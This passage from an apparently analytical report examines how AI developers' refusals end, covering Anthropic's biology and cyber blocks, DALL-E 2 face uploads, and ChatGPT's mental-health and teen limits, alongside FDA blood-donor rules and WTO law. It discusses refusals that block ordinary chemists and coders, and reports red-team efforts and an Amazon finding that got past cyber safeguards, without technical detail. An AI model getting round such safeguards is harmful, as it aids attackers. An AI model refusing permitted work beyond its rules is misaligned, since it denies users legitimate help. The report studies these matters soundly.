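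Other results were less alarming. Testers found errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and figures for doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. The model rarely produced a new idea, and one of the chemistry experts gave its help a score of 0. In a test of designing DNA to get past gene synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test is a good indicator of real success. The company again concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though the model "may cross" the lower threshold for known ones. Anthropic kept the wider biology block because of the model's advanced abilities.

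If the invented developer judged findings like these to be three times as probable when lifting the refusal is harmful as when it is safe, its odds of harm would rise from 1:4 to 3:4. It would then have to cut those odds by a factor of 75 to lift the refusal, so the evidence it had looked for and found would make the refusal last longer.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic chose the experts and the scoring scheme, and decided what to publish. It also says it wants biologists to use its best models, so it has a commercial reason to find that answering their questions is safe. A finding of danger that loses the company customers is therefore a little more credible than a reassuring figure for its new classifier, although a claim that a model is dangerously capable can also be advertising.

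The evidence concerns only help with weapons, but the block on molecular design also stops chemists who are working on ordinary drugs. Anthropic justifies stopping them on the grounds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. This justification depends on how hard it is to tell the two kinds of request apart, so a better classifier or a check on the user's identity could weaken it without any new evidence about weapons.

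### Finding software flaws and exploiting them

Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with a looser restriction on cybersecurity. Any user could now ask it to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still refused to search compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers, for vulnerabilities or to write exploits, which turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Anthropic had already made the same change for Claude Opus 5.

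The original Fable 5 had a different boundary between blocked and allowed requests. After the model's relaunch in July, Anthropic published a list that sorted cyber requests into four groups. Fable 5 was meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes exploits. It also blocked a large share of low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin, and sometimes blocked benign ones by mistake. Searching for a vulnerability was low-risk if other widely available models could find it; otherwise, Anthropic wanted to block the search.

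Anthropic says it drew the September line to help defenders without helping attackers. Companies defending their own software usually have the source code, while people searching compiled files more often lack it because the software belongs to someone else. Anthropic had also cited a long-standing view among security experts that finding vulnerabilities and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers.

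Anthropic argues that the benefits outweigh the harm. It concedes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a security patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking exploits. The Hacker News (2026) describes experiments in which Claude Mythos Preview did this, producing working attacks on Linux, each taking under a day and costing a few thousand dollars or less. The case for letting everyone search for vulnerabilities therefore depends on how well the block on exploits works and how few attackers can write exploits with another model.

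Anthropic's capability tests supply a further argument for the border, although the company does not give it as its reason. The system card compares three models with their safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a vulnerability in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Top scores for exploiting what it found | 4 | 13 | 17 |
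| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Mythos 5.1, the model underneath Fable 5.1, is no better than Opus 5 at finding vulnerabilities on this test. Opus 5 would already search source code for anyone, so letting Fable 5.1 do so gives people little they didn't already have. The models differ much more at writing exploits, so lifting that part of the refusal would add a good deal. The first row comes closest, of all the evidence in these cases, to showing that the content itself is safe. But it shows only that Fable 5.1 is about as safe as Opus 5 in this respect, and Anthropic relied on the same argument about defenders and attackers for Opus 5.

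Anthropic also published evidence about the refusals that remained. It sampled real requests, had a language model decide which were defensive, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of those than Fable 5 did. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to reproduce known exploits, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers got an exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied critical parts. Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

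Such results usually don't help a developer decide whether to lift a refusal, but they are relevant to narrowing this one, because the danger of finding a vulnerability lies largely in the next step. The four sessions with a second model are less reassuring. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added nothing, but it presents this as an expectation, not a test result.

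Anthropic said it expected to keep its remaining block on exploits until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. Its reason was that a hired security tester and a criminal may send the same request, and they differ in who they are and whether they have permission. Better access controls would let some people through without showing that the answers were safe for everyone else.

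### Eighteen days under export controls

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

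According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this began after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and their report reached the government. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

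On 26 June the government loosened its controls to let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but gave no results.

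Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the repair influenced the decision. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The commitments Anthropic lists include giving officials early access to models and safeguards, telling them quickly about serious ways past those safeguards, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. The repair to Fable 5's classifier also cannot by itself explain the release of Mythos 5, which runs with fewer safeguards.

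The Amazon report gave both sides something they could test. If testers try a reported technique 300 times and the classifier blocks every attempt, the rule of three puts the technique's success rate below about 1 percent. Such a test is quick and harmless. But it would not have been enough if the government had acted because somebody might find a way past the safeguards. No matter how many attempts the classifier blocked, some techniques would remain untried, and Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to such techniques.

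The precaution on Claude Opus 4 rested on an equally open-ended doubt about everything the model might help someone do. Anthropic had not announced an end to the precaution when it retired the model, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days.

The government could have kept the controls until it had broader assurance, since one successful technique is a reason to suspect there are others. Officials chose instead to accept a repair and a set of promises. Whether a restriction has an end point therefore depends partly on what the people who imposed it will accept as sufficient.

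As the government lifted its restriction, Anthropic returned Fable 5 to users with broader refusals than it had at launch. Anthropic had found in tests that several less capable models, including the rival GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. By its account, the technique exposed no ability unique to Fable 5 and involved only routine defensive work. A developer might use such evidence of no uplift to justify answering these requests, but Anthropic blocked them and acknowledged that the new classifier would also stop more harmless coding and debugging.

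### Faces in DALL-E 2

An earlier restriction, on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, also ended after a change to the safeguards. When OpenAI opened the system to a wider public in July 2022, it blocked uploads of any photograph that contained a realistic face, to prevent people from making deceptive images of others.

Two months later OpenAI allowed such uploads. In its message to users, OpenAI mentioned people who wanted to try out hairstyles or edit family photographs, and a surgeon who had used the system to show patients what reconstruction might look like. It also said it had improved how it detected and responded to misuse. Users still needed the consent of anyone they pictured, and OpenAI kept its filters against sexual, political and violent images.

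The complaints were good evidence of how the refusal hindered users, and they would have lowered OpenAI's loss ratio. The improved detection was a reason to expect fewer harmful images to get through, but OpenAI did not publish an error rate with the announcement, so users had to take the improvement on trust. OpenAI was betting that it could now catch enough of the harmful images, and did not argue that altered pictures of real people had turned out to be harmless. A bet of that size was reasonable because a single misleading picture does limited damage, which a company can reduce by removing the picture and closing the account.

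### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI restricted ChatGPT after reports of harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of care over mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He said, without including any data, that the company had since mitigated the serious issues and would relax the restrictions in most cases.

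OpenAI published some evidence on 27 October. Clinicians had helped it define a good reply to a person in distress. An updated version of GPT-5 met that standard 91 percent of the time in OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. When clinicians judged replies themselves, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the standard was somewhat uncertain.

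In the same publication, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users have conversations in a given week that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9 percent failure rate does not apply to all of these people, but even a much lower rate could mean thousands of bad replies a week.

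These figures measured how well ChatGPT's replies to people in distress met a written standard, not what happened to those people afterwards or how the relaxed version affected everyone else. A developer could study both. Distress often shows in the conversation, and relatives may later find the record, so the feedback is less one-sided than it is for weapons.

Altman had also promised that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from December 2025. In December, OpenAI postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026 because it first wanted to get better at telling adults from teenagers. It was waiting for evidence that its age check was accurate. That evidence could settle most of the question, because few people had argued that the content was dangerous for adults. By contrast, even a perfect identity check on Fable 5's users would not show what a qualified virologist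 might do with the answers.

### Has a refusal ended because the content proved harmless?

None of these five restrictions ended that way. The restriction on searching source code for vulnerabilities comes closest, but Anthropic argued that the benefit of lifting it was larger than the harm. Anthropic came closer to showing that the answers added nothing with the technique in the Amazon report, and it responded by blocking them. OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 model is another possible case, but OpenAI acted partly because other groups had built similar models.

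A refusal can become unnecessary even if no one has shown that the refused content is harmless. In a draft scale for rating ways around its cyber safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before any tool could detect the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behavior from the model is rated zero. Fable 5's original rule on vulnerabilities worked in this way, because it would block fewer searches whenever other models improved.

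The same could happen in biology if open-weight models began giving the help that Fable 5 withholds. Anthropic's claim of significant uplift would then no longer be true, although the total danger might well be greater than when the refusal began.

Some counterexamples may have gone unrecorded. A company has little reason to announce that its new model answers a question the old one refused, especially if the question is awkward. Developers retrain their models every few months, and a refusal added as a precaution can disappear in the process without anyone recording why.

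## How a restriction can be written to collect its own evidence

In September 1985 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that US blood centres indefinitely turn away any man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977. Because those men gave no blood, nobody could measure how much of their blood would have carried HIV. The United States lifted this blanket ban in steps as evidence came in.

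### From a lifetime ban to individual questions

FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023) describes the history of the ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men. AIDS cases were heavily concentrated in this group, and before blood centres could test for HIV, the risk of transmission was about 1 in 2,500 units of blood. FDA approved the first test in 1985, the year the ban began, but the ban lasted another thirty years. Officials held public meetings about it from the 1990s onwards, but the government didn't ask a working group to explore a change based on data until 2010. The group arranged several studies, including one on risk factors among accepted donors and one on whether donors understood the screening questions. The results arrived in 2014, and FDA changed the rule the next year.

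| Year | FDA's recommendation for men who have sex with men | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Exclude indefinitely | High rates of infection in the group |
| 2015 | Wait 12 months after sex with a man | The working group's studies; experience in countries that had already shortened the wait, including Australia |
| 2020 | Wait 3 months | Infections among US donors after the 2015 change; experience in Britain and Canada; tests that detect HIV within 3 months |
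| 2023 | Answer the same questions as every other donor | Experience in Britain and Canada; US donor surveillance; the ADVANCE study |

Under the 2023 rule, blood centres ask everyone about new or multiple sexual partners in the past three months. Donors who report either and have had anal sex in that time must wait three months before giving blood. Anyone taking pills to prevent HIV (PrEP) must also wait three months, because the drugs can delay when a test detects an infection.

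FDA funded the ADVANCE study to find out whether such questions could identify men at lower risk. The study recruited sexually active men in eight metropolitan areas, all of whom the three-month rule would have excluded (Custer, Whitaker and colleagues, 2023, *HIV Risk Behavior Profiles Among Men Who Have Sex with Men*). Of the 1,566 men who gave blood samples, four had HIV, and none had caught it recently. In the past three months, 66.2 percent of the HIV-negative men not taking PrEP had only one partner or no anal sex, and 69.0 percent had no new partner or no anal sex with a new partner. Overall, about 24.5 percent might qualify to give blood.

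Recent infections are the most dangerous because tests catch older ones. The study found no recent infections among 1,566 men, which by the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1 in 520 such men had one. That is far too weak to show that the new policy is safe for a blood supply in which the risk of HIV is below one in a million. Custer and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to compare the new policy's safety with the old one's. It did show evidence that the questions could sort donors, which is the kind of evidence a developer needs to narrow a refusal.

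The evidence on safety came from counting infections before and after each change. *Current advances in 2025*, a review by a committee of transfusion specialists, compares the years under the 12-month wait with those under the 3-month wait. New HIV infections among first-time donors fell from 2.82 to 1.88 per 100,000 person-years. In data covering about 60 percent of the US blood supply, the estimated risk that an infected donation would go undetected fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million. These figures make a large increase in risk unlikely, but they don't prove that the shorter wait had no effect, because HIV may have been declining for other reasons.

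### What blood centres can count

Blood centres must test every donation for HIV. If a newly accepted donor is infected, the test usually reveals it before the blood reaches a patient, so the centre gets the outcome without the harm. The exception is a donation made in the short window after infection, when the virus is still undetectable. Researchers can estimate how often that happens from the infections they do count:

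$$\text{risk per donation} \approx \text{new infections per donor per year} \times \frac{\text{window in days}}{365}$$

Custer and colleagues estimated the window at about 10 days. In the larger data set, donors under the 3-month rule had 1.03 new infections per 100,000 person-years. With that window, the risk is about 0.28 per million donations, close to the published 0.23. Confirming a risk that low by following patients would take more than ten million transfusions with no transmissions. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations* (Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen publications that model the effects of easing these bans, all of which estimated the risk of undetected infection.

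An AI developer that fears a rare catastrophe has no equivalent of the test or the formula. Experts can count dangerous-looking answers, but nobody knows how many such answers lead to one attack. The FDA could also learn from Australia, Britain and Canada, which looked for infections among their own donors, but a developer whose competitors answer freely cannot rely on those competitors to count attacks.

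*Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy* (Saxton, Tan and colleagues, 2026) warns that broad exclusions may lead more people to break the rules, and AI refusals share this weakness. A donor who lies about his sex life still has his blood tested, but a user who disguises a question may get an answer that nobody checks.

### A legal duty to look for evidence

Trade law has a rule for restrictions that a government adopts before the science is settled. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures covers import rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease and pests. It lets a country adopt such a rule provisionally on four conditions:

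- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases the rule on the pertinent information it does have.
- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the rule within a reasonable period of time.

*Japan* (1999), a ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body, applied these conditions to a dispute about fruit and nuts. Japan banned apples, cherries, walnuts and five other products from the United States and elsewhere because they could carry the codling moth, a pest. An exporting country could get the ban on a product lifted by proving that a treatment, in practice fumigation, protected Japan as well as the ban did. But it then had to test the treatment again for each additional variety of that product, a requirement the United States challenged.

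Japan replied that it was gathering information through its experience of successful imports, and that Article 5.7 required it only to seek information, not to find any. The Appellate Body agreed that the article does not require a particular result. But the information must be relevant to the risk, and Japan's did not address whether fumigation worked less well on some varieties than on others. How long a period is reasonable depends partly on how hard the information is to get. The lower panel had found that getting it would be relatively easy, so Japan had taken too long, even though its duty to review dated only from January 1995. All four conditions must hold, so Japan lost on this point.

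The lack of research also hurt the United States, which had argued that one test per product would protect Japan just as well. The panel was not convinced there was enough evidence for this, and the Appellate Body let that finding stand. One of the panel's scientific advisers thought neither side had a scientific basis for generalising about all varieties, and regretted that nobody had set up a research programme.

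A developer under a similar duty could not justify an old refusal by pointing to years without an attack. It would have to look for evidence about the answers it withholds. But that evidence is hard to get for weapons information, so a "reasonable period" might last many years. Exporting countries can also enforce Article 5.7 by bringing a case, while a biologist whose question a chatbot refuses has no comparable tribunal.

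### Designs for an AI refusal

A developer could write some of these duties into a refusal when it adopts it. The simplest is to set either a review date, when the developer has to reconsider the refusal, or an expiry date, when the refusal ends unless the developer renews it. A date shows whether the developer has looked for evidence about harm, though it doesn't produce any. It makes most sense when it matches the time a particular study needs. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for instance, took about eight months from start to publication, so a refusal awaiting a similar trial could come up for review after a year.

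The developer can also state in advance what evidence would lead it to lift the refusal. It might promise to lift it if a trial with 95 percent power rules out a rise of more than 5 percentage points in novices' success. At the success rates in the laboratory trial, that would take about 400 people per group. A limit of 1 point would take more than 10,000 per group, so a developer that chose it would in effect be announcing a permanent refusal. Written criteria therefore let outsiders judge from the start whether a refusal is provisional. The criteria should also cover ambiguous results, since Anthropic found its own thresholds hard to apply.

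Grading unreleased answers is the closest equivalent to testing donated blood. The developer draws a random sample of blocked requests, has an unrestricted copy of the model answer them in a secure system, and asks specialists whether each answer is correct and would help someone do harm. It can mix in answers already known to be dangerous to check that the graders notice them. If 600 requests yield no dangerous answers, the rule of three puts the dangerous share below about 0.5 percent. With a million blocked requests a month, that could still mean 5,000 dangerous answers, so the developer should sample the most worrying requests more heavily. If the model fails even on those, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, the developer still won't know what users would have done with the answers. The developer also has to protect the resulting store of dangerous material.

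Another design requires whoever imposes a refusal to pay for a trial of whether it is needed. The FDA paid for such a trial, ADVANCE, while Japan left the proof to the exporting countries. The case for charging the developer is that users of a closed model cannot run the trial themselves, because only the developer can provide a copy without the refusal. A developer that wants a particular answer could still fund a trial too small to find any other, so someone independent should set its size and design. Even a well-funded trial can be slow. ADVANCE took almost two years to enrol its participants, and its organisers raised the upper age limit from 30 to 39 to help recruit enough people.

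The last design answers a small random share of borderline requests, so every kind of request has some chance of being answered. Wei cites work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a decision-maker who accepts some cases at random can learn the best policy, while one who uses a fixed cut-off may never learn it.

Suppose a developer receives 100,000 borderline questions about computer security in a month and answers a random 1 percent of them. If 2 of those 1,000 answers lead to confirmed misuse, the developer can estimate that answering everything would have led to about 200 cases, with a plausible range of roughly 24 to 720. The people who get answers are a fair sample of those who ask, unlike the vetted users in a trusted access programme. But an attacker who rewords a question 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. To prevent this, the developer would have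 to randomly select accounts rather than individual requests, and watch for people who open many accounts.

### When evidence is worth its risk

Whether any of these designs is worth using depends on how the evidence could change the decision. The invented developer, with a 20 percent chance that the refusal is necessary and a loss ratio of 100, expects to lose 0.8 by keeping the refusal and 20 by lifting it. A perfect study could reduce its expected loss by at most 0.8.

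Suppose it can run a harmless study, such as expert grading, that the model would pass in 90 percent of cases where lifting is safe and 2 percent of cases where it is harmful. A pass would cut the odds from 1:4 to 1:180, enough to lift the refusal. The expected loss, before the cost of the study, would be

$$0.2 \times 0.02 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.48$$

The study is therefore worth 0.32 times the cost of an unnecessary refusal. If that refusal would cost users $10 million, the developer should pay up to $3.2 million for the study. But if the model would also pass in 5 percent of harmful cases, a pass would cut the odds of harm only to 1:72. The study would then be worth nothing, because the developer would keep the refusal whatever the result.

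Now suppose the developer gets its evidence by answering a random share of real requests. It plans to answer enough of them to cause four incidents on average if lifting the refusal is harmful, and none if it is safe. It will restore the full refusal after the first incident. If lifting is harmful, the trial would finish without an incident only 1.83 percent of the time, so a clean result would cut the odds that lifting is harmful to about 1:218.

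If the harm consists of many small incidents, such as hijacked accounts, the trial is a good idea. Say that lifting a necessary refusal would lead to 1,000 incidents, each with a loss of 0.1. The trial then answers only 0.4 percent of requests, and if the developer notices the first incident at once, the expected loss is

$$0.2 \times (0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.0183 \times 100) \approx 0.39$$

If the harm is instead a single epidemic with a loss of 100, the developer cannot limit the loss by stopping after the first incident, because that incident is the whole loss. When lifting the refusal is harmful, the trial has a 98 percent chance of causing the epidemic. In the other 2 percent of cases, the epidemic happens after the trial, when the developer wrongly lifts the refusal. The expected loss is 20, the same as from lifting the refusal without a trial.

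| Choice | Expected loss if harm comes in 1,000 small incidents | Expected loss if harm is one irreversible epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the refusal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lift it now | 20 | 20 |
| Run the harmless study first | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Answer a random share first | 0.39 | 20 |

A shorter trial doesn't help. With half as many answers, the chance of an epidemic if lifting is harmful is still 86 percent, and a clean result leaves the odds at about 1:30. The developer would have taken the risk and would still have to keep the refusal. For irreversible harms, only evidence that doesn't depend on releasing the answers can be worth collecting.

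### Do expiry dates force a blind decision?

One objection to expiry dates is that a refusal could lapse automatically before anyone has collected the evidence, giving users the answers while the danger is still unknown. The date could also fall just before a product launch, when the company has the most to gain from dropping the refusal.

This is a good argument against automatic lapse, but a developer can set an expiry date and still be free to renew the refusal. To renew, it would have to publish what evidence it had looked for, what it had found and why that was not enough, even if it still could not tell whether the answers were dangerous. Keeping a refusal with no expiry date is also a decision made without evidence, but nobody has to defend it.

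Outside pressure sometimes determines when a restriction changes, whatever was planned. The FDA issued its 2020 change to blood donor rules for immediate use because of the COVID-19 emergency and reported blood shortages. It could act on evidence because it had been tracking infections among donors since the previous change.

Renewal could still become a formality in which the developer publishes the same paragraph every year. One remedy is to let an outside body design the next study after a second renewal. If that body concludes that no safe study could change the decision, the developer should call the refusal permanent and defend it as a permanent rule.

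### OpenAI's limits for teenagers

These designs could apply to a restriction OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026, under which ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question appears harmless (CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*; Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had described training ChatGPT to distinguish ordinary talk about violence from conversations moving towards threats. The new limits apply to teenagers' questions about weapons even without any sign of violent intent.

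OpenAI said it would introduce the safeguards over the following weeks and keep refining them. The coverage mentions no expiry date and no result that would lead the company to lift them. The only exception it describes is for adults whom the system has mistaken for minors, who can verify their age and ask for the limits to be removed (El Destape, *OpenAI endurece los límites de ChatGPT*). Those requests can help OpenAI measure how often its age estimates are wrong, but they don't show whether the withheld answers are dangerous for a 16-year-old.

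OpenAI may not intend the limits to be provisional. Many rules for minors are permanent, and a company can reasonably decide that teenagers don't need practical details about weapons from a chatbot. If so, OpenAI doesn't need to set an expiry date, though it could still measure how many harmless questions the limits block.

OpenAI could regularly publish figures on its new limits in its Community Safety Report. Engadget reports that the company plans the first one for early 2027, with updates every six months. According to El Destape, OpenAI already tracks its reports to the authorities about imminent threats of violence, and made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers threats OpenAI detected, so it doesn't show whether the answers withheld under the new limits were dangerous. To find out, OpenAI could have experts grade a sample of the answers ChatGPT now withholds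 from teenagers, and publish how many contained anything that would help someone commit violence.
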